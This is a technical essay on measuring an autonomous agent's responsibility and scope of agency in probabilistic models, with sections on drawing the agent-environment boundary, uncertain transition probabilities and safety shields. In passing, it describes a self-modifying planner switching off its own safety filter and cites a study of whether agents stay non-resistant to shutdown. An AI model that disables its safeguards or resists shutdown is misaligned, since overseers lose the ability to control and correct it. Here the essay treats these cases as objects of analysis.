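Suppose that three carts approach, that any two of them going is enough to hurt the person, and that all three go. No cart guaranteed the harm alone, and none could have prevented it alone, so none is actively or passively responsible. All three are contributively responsible, because any two were enough to cause the harm and neither of the two was enough without the other. In a world without chance, at least one agent is contributively responsible for any avoidable outcome that occurs, because the whole group's actions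 were enough for the outcome and one can remove agents from the group until every remaining member is needed. None of the three kinds of responsibility applies to an inevitable outcome.

Mu and Oren measure an agent's responsibility by comparing sets of possible histories, which are sequences of states and joint actions. For active responsibility, they compare the histories in which the agent's actions lead to the outcome with those in which the group avoids it. A proportional measure counts the histories in each set, a probabilistic measure adds up their probabilities, and an entropy measure uses the rate at which the number of histories grows with their length.

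The entropy measure is meant for long runs. Suppose one agent must maintain some condition at every step, another must do so only once in every hundred steps, and both have an even chance of success at each step. The second task is far easier, but over an unlimited run both have a success probability of 0. The entropy measure gives 0.5 for the harder task and almost 1 for the easier one.

Mu and Oren tried the measures on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each of two players cooperates with probability 0.75 and defects with probability 0.25. In one outcome they examined, the players' choices have matched in every round so far. The probability of a match is 0.625 in each round, so the probability of the outcome is about 0.1 after five rounds and less than 0.0001 after twenty. The number of histories that fit the outcome still doubles every round, so its entropy hardly changes. The measures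 gave different results for all three kinds of responsibility. Mu and Oren take this as evidence that each measure is useful, but the test has no independent standard for judging which result is right. They leave the connection with the Shapley value to future work.

### Agents that weigh responsibility against reward

The May 2026 paper *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, which Mu wrote with Muhammad Najib, uses the Shapley value. In its example, two vehicles at a snowy junction crash unless at least one stops. The first fails to stop with probability 0.2 when it brakes, and the second with probability 0.6, but neither brakes.

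For each group of vehicles, the method calculates the chance of a crash if that group acts as it did and the other vehicles do their best to prevent one.

| Vehicles that act as they did | Lowest chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 |
| the first only | 0.6 |
| the second only | 0.2 |
| both | 1 |

The first vehicle's degree of responsibility is the average of what it adds when it joins first and when it joins second:

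½ · (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ · (1 − 0.2) = 0.64.

The first vehicle's share is 0.64 and the second's is 0.24. They add up to 0.88, the part of the risk that the two vehicles could have avoided together. The first vehicle's share is larger because its brakes were more likely to work.

This is reasonable if the condition of the brakes is simply a fact about the vehicles. But if the first vehicle's owner had let its brakes wear out until they also failed with probability 0.6, both vehicles would have a degree of responsibility of 0.32. Neglecting the brakes would have halved the first vehicle's responsibility and raised the second's, even though the second vehicle had not changed.

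Agents can also take their responsibility into account before they act. Each agent then maximises its expected reward minus λ times its degree of responsibility, where λ is the weight given to responsibility. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own. For outcomes that amount to reaching or avoiding certain states, a computer can find an equilibrium using memory polynomial in the size of the model.

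Suppose each of the two carts loses 1 unit if it brakes and only the penalty for responsibility if it goes. If both go, each loses λ/2. If only one goes, it bears all the responsibility and loses λ. When λ is above 2, each cart does better to brake, whatever the other does. When λ is between 1 and 2, each does better to copy the other, so both braking and both going are equilibria. When λ is below 1, both go.

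A penalty based on marginal contribution would be much less effective. If the other cart goes, a cart's marginal contribution is 0 whatever it does, and braking still loses it 1 unit. Both carts going would therefore remain an equilibrium, however large the penalty. This is a practical reason to assign each cart half the responsibility, even for someone who doubts that each deserves half.

### Working from the record of a crash

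Unlike the methods so far, which need the agents' policies, the method in *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) needs only a multi-agent MDP and a record of what happened. For each moment and each group of agents, Niu and colleagues imagine that the group takes its safest actions while everyone else repeats what they did, and that everyone acts as safely as possible from the next moment on. They calculate the chance of a crash in each case, add the results over all moments, and use the Shapley value to divide the total among the agents. Finally, they scale the shares to add up to 1.

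Researchers used a driving simulator to recreate three crashes from the records of the US road safety agency. The model divides the road into cells about as long as a vehicle and assumes that every manoeuvre succeeds.

| Crash | Shares of responsibility | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| A car hits a stationary pedestrian while another car drives alongside | 1 for the car that hit the pedestrian, 0 for the other | 3 |
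| A car making a U-turn collides with a motorcycle while a third vehicle drives by | 0.5 each for the car and the motorcycle, 0 for the third vehicle | 88 |
| A car leaving a petrol station merges into the path of a truck | 1 for the car, 0 for the truck | 1.6 |

Most traffic courts would find the equal split in the second crash surprising. The car and the motorcycle share responsibility equally because either could have stopped in time, regardless of who had right of way. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that the method leaves out traffic law and custom. In the third crash, the truck gets no responsibility because its only action in the model is to carry on in its lane. If it could have braked, it might have received a share. The modeller's choice of available actions therefore matters as much here as the comparison set does for a single agent.

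Scaling the shares to add up to 1 also hides how much the agents could have changed the outcome. If the two carts could only have reduced the chance of harm from 1 to 0.99, each would still get a share of 0.5, whereas the May 2026 method would give each a degree of 0.005.

To save time when there are many agents, Niu and colleagues propose first changing one agent's action at a time and keeping only the agents whose change would have made the crash less likely. This shortcut excludes both carts, although the full calculation assigns each half the responsibility. It fails for the same reason as the two separate MDPs. They also propose ignoring distant vehicles, which is safer when influence fades quickly with distance.

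### Which rule to choose

Changing one detail of the two-cart example shows how far the rules disagree. Suppose the person now escapes if either cart brakes, and both carts still go.

| Rule | Both carts must brake | One braking is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 each | 1 each |
| Max-efficient rationality | 0 each | 1 in total, with the split left open |
| Shapley value and Banzhaf index | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
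| Average participation | 1/6 each | 1/2 each |
| Chockler and Halpern's degree | 1/2 each | 1 each |
| Active responsibility | both | neither |
| Passive responsibility | neither | both |
| Contributive responsibility | both | both |

More facts about the carts would not settle which row is correct, because every rule uses the same model and the same event. Under marginal contribution, a cart is not responsible if the person would have been hurt anyway. That is true of each cart in the first case, so the victim can hold nobody responsible. The Shapley value does not excuse a cart on those grounds, but it gives the same answer in both cases, even though each cart could have saved the person alone only in the second. Anyone who thinks that greater power to prevent harm brings greater responsibility has a reason to prefer a rule that distinguishes the two cases.

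The rules also treat luck differently. Most definitions of responsibility for an event apply only if the event happens, so two carts that both go and happen to miss each other would bear no responsibility. Gladyshev, Alechina and colleagues challenge this assumption in *Reasoning About Responsibility for Taking Risks*. The 2021 blame rules already depart from it, because they use expected rewards and so treat lucky and unlucky carts alike.

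Triantafyllou and colleagues conclude that no single rule is best, and warn that applying a generic one without further justification could harm the agents it blames. A fund that compensates victims needs shares that add up to the whole loss, while a manufacturer retraining its carts needs a rule under which a cart never gets more blame for doing better. The 2021 theorem shows that no rule can meet both needs if it also treats equal contributors equally and assigns no blame to those who made no difference, so somebody has to decide which purpose matters more.

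## Where the agent ends and its environment begins

To divide blame between two carts, an investigator must first decide what belongs to each cart. A cart's parts include brakes, a planner that chooses actions, and perhaps a safety filter. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) defines a safety filter as an automatic mechanism that monitors an autonomous system and changes its intended actions when it detects a risk. An MDP separates the agent, which chooses actions, from the environment, which responds to them. The cart's wiring does not determine whether the filter belongs to the agent or the environment.

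### A filter that brakes for the cart

Suppose the planner always chooses to go, but a filter changes this command to brake whenever the cart is in Near. The cart then behaves like go-brake, so its chance of hitting the person is 0.4.

If the filter counts as part of the planner's environment, going in Near leads to Hit with probability 0.4, just as braking does, so the planner has no scope there. If the planner and the filter together are the agent, the original transition table still applies. Going in Near then leads to Hit with probability 0.8, and the scope remains 0.4.

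| | Filter as environment | Filter as part of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of agency at Far | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Scope of agency at Near | 0 | 0.40 |
| Intention quotient over Far and Near | 1 | 0.31 |
| Chance of Hit from Far | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both columns describe the same cart on the same road. The planner has a quotient of 1 because it took the more dangerous option in Far, the only place where it had any influence. The whole cart has a quotient of 0.31 because it braked in Near.

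The scope of 0.40 also depends on the comparison set. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) compare the two ways of treating a filter when training an agent, and each gives a different MDP. When they count the filter as part of the policy, only the actions it allows remain. The cart in Near could then only brake, so the scope would again be 0. To get 0.40, the investigator must include carts without the filter in the comparison set. That is fair when judging a manufacturer who could have left the filter out, but not when judging a programmer who had no access to it.

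Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable expected reward is the same in both MDPs. The boundary can still affect training, because the filter replaces many unsafe actions with the same safe one, which makes their results indistinguishable to the learner. A planner trained behind the cart's filter gets the same result from going and braking in Near, so its rewards don't teach it to brake there. The planner could be dangerous if someone later removed the filter. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes.

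The table also assumes that the filter always works. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of models and learning methods for machines that act in the physical world, notes that a failure in shared memory or power can disable both a policy and its safeguards. If the filter fails one time in ten, going in Near leads to Hit with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.44, and the planner's scope there is 0.04.

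### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every measurement of agency depends on a reference frame, a set of choices that the observer has to make. They start from a standard definition of agency with four properties and argue that each requires such a choice.

The first property is individuality, which means that a boundary separates the system from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick in a person's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. *Cartesian Frames* (2021) builds a formal theory on this idea, in which each way of dividing the world into agent and environment gives a different frame. A company can be a single agent in one frame and several departments in another.

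An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings meets this condition, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it does not. Abel and colleagues rely here on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent only if it would change its policy when the effects of its actions changed. A mouse that goes right to find cheese would go left if it learned that the cheese had moved. A thermostat would not adapt if its heater started cooling the room, so it is not an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Likewise, a cart with a fixed program is not an agent, but the cart together with its training process is. Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on which variables the modeller includes.

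The third property is having goals. An observer can find a goal to fit any behaviour. Even a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, and a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything a system does. To rule out these empty goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's test of whether it is useful to treat the system as having a goal.

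Finally, an agent must adapt to what it experiences. The go-brake cart acts differently in Far and in Near but always follows the same rule. It is therefore adaptive only if the observer counts a change of action as adaptation even when the rule stays the same.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and offer neither a formal proof nor a principle for choosing a frame. Their examples show that some judgements change with the frame, but others may be the same in every reasonable frame. On the icy road, for instance, the scope is 0 wherever the investigator puts the filter. An investigator can repeat the calculation for each plausible boundary and report which results stay the same. The scope of agency requires only the first of the four choices, the boundary, so it can be calculated for a thermostat without settling whether a thermostat has goals.

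*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects to boundaries that observers draw, because if an outside agent must separate a system from its environment, another agent must do the same for that agent, and so on without end. This is a problem for a theory of how agents come to exist, but not for an accident inquiry, which can take the existence of its investigators as given.

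### Which quantities change

In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) works out which quantities in reinforcement learning depend on where the boundary between agent and environment is drawn. For example, programs that play video games often shrink the screen image before a neural network processes it. This step can count as part of the environment or part of the agent, and the choice generally changes the optimal value function, which gives the best expected total reward from each state.

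The modeller's choice of states can also determine whether a theorem's assumptions hold. In Jiang's smallest example, a learner faces situation A or B with equal probability and has only one action, which earns 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can only predict 0.5 for both. If A and B are separate states, that prediction is wrong in each, so the standard assumption that the learner can represent the true values is false. If the modeller merges A and B into one state with a random reward, the prediction is correct. The learner and its data are the same in both cases, yet a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of 0.5 with the merged state and only −0.5 with separate states, which is uninformative because the reward is never below 0.

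Jiang also shows that the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because anyone can estimate it by running the policy and averaging the results. This is why the chance of a collision under the cart's own program is 0.4 in both columns of the table for the filtered cart. The scope and the quotient differ because they use p_max and p_min, which are optimal values for an agent rewarded for reaching or avoiding Hit. A fleet owner can therefore measure an accident rate without drawing a boundary, but has to draw one to calculate how much lower the rate could have been.

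At one extreme, which Jiang calls boundary 0, the environment's state contains all the random numbers that the run will use, so every action has only one possible result. In Near, the scope is 1 on visits where going and braking would end differently, and 0 on all other visits. The average scope over all visits lies between 0.4 and 0.8, depending on the causal model. With this boundary, asking what the cart could have done means asking what would have happened with the same luck, although no real cart could use the random numbers to choose its actions.

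### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, object that the usual models put the agent outside the world it acts on. Their character Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. A second character, Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it. She can also reason about and alter herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

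Even the idea of an alternative action is a problem for an agent like Emmy. Suppose an agent must choose between a $5 note and a $10 note, and knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5. It then assigns a probability of 0 to taking the $10, so the usual formula for that choice's expected result divides 0 by 0. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that searches for proofs about the result of each choice. Given enough time, it proves that taking the $10 would bring nothing, and so takes the $5. The proof is valid because the program never takes the $10, and in logic a false condition implies anything.

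An investigator who studies the cart from outside avoids this problem. The transition table gives the result of braking in Near even if the cart never brakes, as long as the table does not depend on the cart's program.

It does depend on the program if the environment contains a copy of the agent. Suppose the two carts that must both brake to save the person run the same program. Judged separately, each had a scope of 0 because the other never braked. But a program that braked would brake in both carts, so if the agent is the program, its scope is 1. Demski and Garrabrant note that an agent may think it controls both copies or only one, depending on how it draws the boundary around itself. Copies are also a problem for AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that an environment containing a second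 AIXI is outside that class.

An agent that can alter itself can also move the boundary between itself and its environment. If the planner can switch off its filter in Far, the filter is no longer a fixed part of the environment, and the planner's highest achievable chance of a collision from Far rises from 0.4 back to 0.8.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, formally model an agent computed by its environment. Conway's Game of Life is one such environment. It is an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. This rule is enough to run any computer program. An agent in this world occupies a finite set of cells, with some for input, some for output, and the rest for its memory and whatever it has learned.

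Lewandowski and colleagues prove that this agent can have a proper boundary, provided that the input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect its internal state over each step of its computation. The rest of the world is then a POMDP, and the agent is a policy with memory. For a real cart, this suggests checking whether anything can change its memory without passing through its sensors. Mud on the camera lens does not break the condition, because its effects arrive through the camera. Heat that corrupts the memory chip does, and so does a remote software update that the model does not list as an input.

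They also prove that the agent's capacity is always finite. An agent with ten two-coloured internal cells has at most 1,024 internal states, so if its input stays constant, its behaviour must begin to repeat within 1,024 steps. A comparison set could therefore contain policies the agent has too little memory to follow, as well as policies it could never find.

### Putting the agent's memory into the state

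Enlarging the state answers part of this objection. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) studies whether an agent that does not resist shutdown in one setting will behave the same way in a similar one. Its model requires a fixed policy, which an agent that learns during use does not have. The paper restores the Markov property by including the agent's memory, or the changing part of its policy, in the state.

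Suppose the cart makes two trips. It starts bold and goes in both Far and Near. If it gets through Near without a collision, it becomes cautious and brakes in both states on the next trip. The state Far no longer determines the chance of a collision, which is 0.8 for a bold cart and 0.04 for a cautious one. The modeller can fix this by splitting each state into a bold copy and a cautious copy, which turns four states into eight. The chance of a collision over two trips is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.808, compared with 0.96 for a cart that stays bold.

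Adding a yes-or-no setting to the state doubles the number of states, but adding a 16-bit number from a neural network multiplies it by 65,536. One such number would take the crosswalk model from 120,000 states to about 7.9 billion, and n of them would multiply the original count by 65,536ⁿ. Gunter and colleagues give the factor as 16ⁿ, which is too low. Adding the full history also greatly increases the number of states, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

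Gunter and colleagues reply that most of the extra states may never occur, and that testers can estimate the chance of shutdown by running a system many times in a sandbox. Such runs show what the agent's own policy does, but not what the best or worst policy would have done. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) gives an example in which a complete model of the environment is infinite, but a model limited to what can happen with the actual agent is finite. The smaller model can't be used to calculate ability either, because p_max and p_min depend on actions the agent never takes.

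A larger state also doesn't determine where the agent ends. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) puts memory and changing policy settings in the agent's internal state, separate from the environment's state. For the cart, the modeller could instead treat boldness as a fixed condition that the planner must obey. The bold copy of Near would then have only one action, and its scope would be 0, compared with 0.4 when both actions are available. The Markov property holds in both models.

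### Choosing the boundary by its purpose

Investigators can also set the boundary by deciding whose choices to examine. A second work titled *Physical AI* (2026), on concepts and techniques, proposes drawing a physical agent's boundary according to who has authority to give commands, which outcomes are observable, and how responsibility is allocated to people or other systems.

For the planner's programmer, the agent is the planner, and the filter and brakes are part of its environment, so weak brakes count as bad luck. The programmer is responsible for the choice to go in Far, which raised the chance of a collision from 0.04 to 0.4, but not for anything in Near. For the maker, the agent is the whole vehicle, including its brakes. If better brakes would have cut the chance of a collision after braking in Near from 0.4 to 0.1, the collision chances the maker could have achieved there range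 from 0.1 to 0.8.

This approach gives each party a suitable calculation, but the results may overlap. Suppose the filter is broken and the planner goes in the state Near. Either a working filter or a planner that braked would have lowered the chance of a collision from 0.8 to 0.4. The programmer and the filter's supplier therefore each have a scope of 0.4, given what the other did, but together they could have lowered the chance by only 0.4. Dividing that 0.4 between them requires another rule, such as the Shapley value, which would assign 0.2 to each.

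Knowing the purpose of an inquiry may also not be enough to determine who was in command. If a cart learns to drive more boldly after months on a customer's quiet streets, neither the programmer nor the customer chose that policy. Following Kenton and colleagues, an investigator could count the learning process as part of the agent, and then examine the maker's decision to let the cart keep learning. But the customer's streets are also part of that process, and Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent does not determine how much of the resulting policy the maker should answer for.

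## How errors in the transition probabilities change the result

Wherever an investigator draws the boundary around the cart, the calculation needs a table of transition probabilities, and so far the numbers in the cart's table have been exact. Suppose instead that engineers know only that braking in Near leads to Hit with some probability p between 0.2 and 0.6. A go-brake cart then hits the person with probability p. The safest policy, brake-brake, has a chance of 0.1p, and the most dangerous one still has 0.8. The intention quotient of go-brake at Far is therefore

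(p − 0.1p) / (0.8 − 0.1p) = 0.9p / (0.8 − 0.1p),

which is 0.23 for p = 0.2 and 0.73 for p = 0.6. Under the thresholds of the crosswalk study, 0.23 is evidence of non-intentional behaviour, and 0.73 falls just short of the 0.75 that counts as evidence of intent. The program and the road are the same in both cases.

The next table adds the quotients over the trace Far, Near.

| p | Go-brake at Far | Go-brake over the trace | Brake-go over the trace | Average scope |
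|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

As p rises, the quotients of the two mixed policies move in opposite directions and cross at p = 0.44. An investigator who estimated p at 0.40 when it was 0.48 would therefore rank them in the wrong order. Go-go keeps a quotient of 1 and brake-brake a quotient of 0 for every p below 0.8, so an error within that range can't make either look better or worse. It can still affect whether there is a verdict, because above p = 0.55 the average scope drops below 0.5 and even go-go receives no verdict.

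A manufacturer who argues that the brakes were poor takes a risk, because poor brakes reduce the scope but also raise the quotient of a cart that relied on braking late.

### Where the numbers come from

Some transition probabilities can be worked out partly from physics. A cart travelling at 5 metres per second needs about 6 metres to stop if the coefficient of friction between tyres and road is 0.2, and about 13 metres if it is 0.1. If a person is 8 metres away, braking prevents a collision whenever the coefficient is above 0.16. Someone still has to find out how often ice makes the road more slippery than that.

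No comparable formula exists for pedestrians, so modellers often rely on an expert's estimate. Simulators can produce thousands of runs with little effort, but any mistake in the simulator carries over into the table of transition probabilities. Records of real operation, such as the mailing data Howard used at Sears, avoid that problem. However, a cart that always keeps going in the Near state leaves no record of how well braking works there.

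If a probability is unknown, the modeller can leave it in the table as a symbol, such as p, which makes the model a parametric MDP. Baier and colleagues survey tools that work out which values of the unknowns satisfy a requirement. For a cart with a device that always brakes, the chance of a collision is 0.1p, so the cart meets a 5 per cent limit if p is at most 0.5. An engineer may be able to justify that bound but not an exact value. The tools that Baier and colleagues survey have handled models with about 100,000 states, but with only two to four unknowns.

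### How many trials are enough

With recorded trials, the size of the sample determines how wide the range has to be. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed set of recorded runs. If the records contain N uses of an action in a state, they extend the range on either side of the estimate by

η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ),

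where δ is the accepted chance that the true value lies outside the range. Suppose that 40 per cent of test stops in Near end in a hit and that δ is 0.05.

| Test stops in Near | Range for p | Go-brake quotient at Far |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.21 to 0.59 | 0.24 to 0.72 |
| 200 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.59 |
| 5,000 | 0.38 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.50 |

After fifty emergency stops in front of a dummy, almost any value from 0.2 to 0.6 would still be possible. Two hundred stops would show clearly that the quotient lies between the thresholds, because quadrupling the number of trials halves the range.

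This formula is simple but gives a wider range than necessary. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which is based on the exact distribution of the number of hits. For 20 hits in 50 stops, it gives a range of about 0.26 to 0.55.

A whole model needs more data than a single row, because all its ranges should hold at once. The usual precaution is to divide δ by the number of uncertain transitions. If all 400,000 transitions of the crosswalk model were uncertain, 50 trials of each action in each state would give ranges of ±0.41 instead of ±0.19. Restoring ±0.19 would take about 225 trials of each action in each state, which adds up to a great many across the whole model.

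No number of trials can prove that a transition never observed is impossible. After 50 stops without a hit, for example, the Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a hit still reaches 0.07. Overlooking a possible transition can do more damage than getting a probability wrong, because it can make the graph searches for probabilities of 0 and 1 give wrong results. Galesloot and colleagues assume that the modeller knows which transitions exist. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also test a weaker assumption, that every possible transition has at least a known minimum probability, so that enough trials would almost certainly have revealed it.

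### Calculating with ranges

An interval MDP has a lower and an upper limit in place of each transition probability. It is a special case of a robust MDP, which allows any set of possible transition tables. Researchers usually describe the calculation as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent, "nature", then picks the worst probabilities that the set allows. For an agent trying to avoid a collision, the recurrence gains an inner maximum:

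x(s) = min over a of [ max over P in U(s, a) of Σ_s′ P(s′) · x(s′) ],

where U(s, a) is the set of distributions that fit the ranges for action a in state s.

With intervals, the inner step is easy because it only has to give each next state its lowest allowed probability, then assign what remains, starting with the most dangerous state and moving on when a state reaches its upper limit. If braking in Far leads to Near with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, and p still lies between 0.2 and 0.6, brake-brake hits the person with probability 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09 in the worst case and 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 in the best case. The result spans a factor of nine because each of the two ranges spans a factor of three.

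The worst case is useful to investigators as well as designers. It shows that the cart could have kept the chance of a collision to 0.09 or less, whichever values in the ranges are true. Its scope of agency at Far was therefore at least 0.8 − 0.09 = 0.71, and a lawyer can use that figure without establishing how well the brakes worked.

The intention quotient needs more care because the same unknown p appears in its numerator and denominator. Suppose only p is uncertain, and a model checker reports separate ranges of 0.2 to 0.6 for go-brake and 0.02 to 0.06 for the safest policy. Combining the extremes gives a quotient between 0.19 and 0.74, but the lower figure requires good brakes for one policy and bad brakes for the other. The true range, using the same p for both policies, is 0.23 to 0.73. The difference is small here, but it could change a verdict in a model with many shared unknowns.

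Errors also build up over time. If each row of the table misplaces at most a share η of its probability, the estimated chance of a collision within T steps is off by at most Tη. The actual error can be close to this limit. If the table puts the collision risk at 0.2 per cent per step instead of 0.1 per cent, an error too small to notice in a single row, the estimated risk over 100 steps nearly doubles, from 9.5 to 18 per cent.

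### When several numbers share a cause

The inner step stays easy only if nature can choose the probabilities for each state separately, a condition called rectangularity. Grand-Clément (2026) explains in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that, under rectangularity, once the agent's policy is fixed, nature faces an ordinary MDP whose "actions" are the allowed probabilities, and value iteration solves it. Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for a single fixed policy is NP-hard in general. The proof links this problem to finding a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), rectangular sets are the only ones for which this kind of recurrence works in general.

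Real unknowns often break the rectangularity condition. Suppose that a steering fault pulls a cart to the left by an unknown amount, and that the cart is equally likely to reach a crossing with people on the left or one with people on the right. The chance of a hit is q at the first crossing and 0.6 − q at the second, with q between 0.1 and 0.5, so the overall chance is 0.3 whatever q is. A rectangular model allows a chance of 0.5 at both crossings and therefore gives a worst case of 0.5, although no single fault could produce it. Rectangular ranges are a safe choice for a designer, who can tolerate some exaggeration, but they are less fair to an accused manufacturer.

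Shared unknowns also make memory useful in a way that it isn't in an ordinary MDP. Suppose that one of two routes is always icy and nobody knows which. In the worst case, a cart without memory can do no better than choose at random each day with equal odds, so it takes the icy route half the time. A cart that remembers its first trip takes the icy route at most once. Grand-Clément uses an example of the same form to prove that the best policy may depend on the whole history. An agent that can learn the transition probabilities as it goes may therefore have had more power to avoid harm than one that can't, even on the same routes.

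### Shields as a test of the model

A model's errors have direct consequences in a shield, a safety filter that uses the model to decide when to overrule the controller. The version in Cano Córdoba's thesis looks k steps ahead and allows action a in state s if

(best chance of avoiding a collision after a) ≥ λ · (best chance of avoiding one from s),

where λ is a limit between 0 and 1.

Suppose the cart has a shield with λ = 0.7 and a planner that always chooses to go. With the correct p of 0.4, going in Far leaves at best a 0.6 chance of avoiding a collision. This is below the threshold of 0.7 × 0.96 = 0.67, so the shield brakes. It also brakes in Near, and the cart's risk is 0.04. If the shield's table wrongly puts p at 0.2, going in Far appears to leave a 0.8 chance, which is above the new threshold of 0.7 × 0.98 = 0.69, so the shield allows it. The shield still brakes in Near, so the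 cart follows go-brake and its real risk is 0.4, ten times as high as with the correct p.

Even with a correct model, a shield of this type, which checks each action separately, can allow a series of risky actions that together exceed the limit on total risk, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit without interfering with some policies that stay within it. Suppose the limit is 0.5, a coin toss sends the cart down one of two streets, and reckless driving in either street is certain to hit someone. A policy of driving recklessly in only one street has a total risk of 0.5, which is within the limit, but a policy of doing so in both has a risk of 1. When the cart starts to drive recklessly in one street, the shield cannot tell which policy it is following, because the shield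 does not know what the cart would have done in the other street.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues get round this obstacle by requiring the agent to divide its remaining risk budget, before each step, among the states that might come next. In the two-street case, the agent could assign the whole budget to the first street, and the shield would then block reckless driving in the second. If the agent states its plans in this form, the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case.

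### A shield in a parking lot

Cano Córdoba's thesis tests a shield on a simulated car that parks itself. A path planner chose the route, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning worked the pedals and steering. The shield could overrule the controller's use of the pedals but not its steering. Each nearby pedestrian had a separate shield, and the car could take only actions that all of them allowed. This kept the models small. Two shields could in theory have no allowed action in common, for example if the car had to accelerate to avoid one pedestrian and brake to avoid another, but this never happened in the tests.

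The car's transition probabilities came from a digital twin of a real vehicle, the Simrod. For each combination of speed and pedal position, the experimenters ran the twin from 100 nearby starting points and counted how often each change in speed occurred. They rounded positions to the nearest 2 metres and speeds to the nearest 2 metres per second, which is coarse for a car that was on average about 4 metres from a pedestrian.

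The numbers for the pedestrians were assumptions. At every step, a pedestrian's velocity along each axis was drawn from a normal distribution centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second for adults, 1 for elderly people and 3 for children. An adult therefore moved in a new random direction at each step, at an average of 2.5 metres per second, which is a jogging pace. The thesis acknowledges that real pedestrians keep some of their momentum.

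To validate the car model, the thesis checked two simplifications, that the change in speed depends mainly on the pedal and that the distance covered is proportional to the starting speed. Both correlations were high. The exceptions were mostly cases of braking at very low speed, where the car stopped before the brakes could have their full effect. These results show that the table is a fair summary of the digital twin, but not that the twin matches the real car. The pedestrian model had no equivalent check.

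The comparison tested the shield against an automatic emergency brake that reacts only to the expected time to collision. It used 20 arrangements of pedestrians, each lasting 20 seconds, and in each one the car would have hit someone if no safety system had acted. The table gives means and standard deviations.

| Measure | Emergency brake only | Both | Shield only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to pedestrian (m) | 4.20 ± 1.00 | 3.95 ± 0.86 | 4.07 ± 0.96 |
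| Time with emergency brake active (%) | 19 ± 11 | 8 ± 8 | – |
| Brake pedal, 0 to 1 | 0.39 ± 0.22 | 0.49 ± 0.26 | 0.29 ± 0.27 |
| Distance to goal (m) | 13.2 ± 4.9 | 14.2 ± 4.4 | 12.8 ± 5.2 |
| Acceleration (m/s²) | 0.49 ± 0.21 | 0.44 ± 0.18 | 0.36 ± 0.20 |
| Jerk (m/s³) | 1.00 ± 0.80 | 0.93 ± 0.86 | 0.65 ± 0.65 |
| Time to collision (s) | 4.2 ± 1.8 | 4.4 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 2.0 |

The shield alone gave a smoother ride, with less braking and a third less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), while keeping about the same distance from pedestrians. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between scenes, but the fall in emergency braking from 19 to 8 per cent is large enough to take seriously. Using both systems together increased braking overall, so the thesis suggests that the combination may be too cautious.

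These figures show that a ride with a shield can be comfortable, but they are little evidence of whether the shield's probabilities were right, because the thesis does not report collisions. A direct test would take the cases where the model estimated the risk of collision at, say, 5 per cent and count how many ended in one when nothing intervened.

Rounding caused a more visible problem in the thesis's earlier driving tests, which used shields designed to withstand anything the other road user might do. The car occasionally entered a state where the shield had no safe strategy, and the method does not define what a shield should do there. No safety violation followed, perhaps because the model was built to overstate the car's acceleration and understate its braking, which left a margin that made up for the rounding.

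### Shields that learn their probabilities

In several 2026 studies, researchers built the shield from data and tested how much the ranges help. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shields based on single best estimates with shields based on ranges, in two versions each of three simulated tasks. They built the shields from between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small and moderate samples, the best-estimate shields often missed the required level of safety, although the agents frequently earned high rewards. The range-based shields met the requirement whenever the researchers could build them, but in some tasks the smallest samples left ranges so wide that no shield could satisfy it. With more data, the rewards approached those earned with a shield based on the true probabilities.

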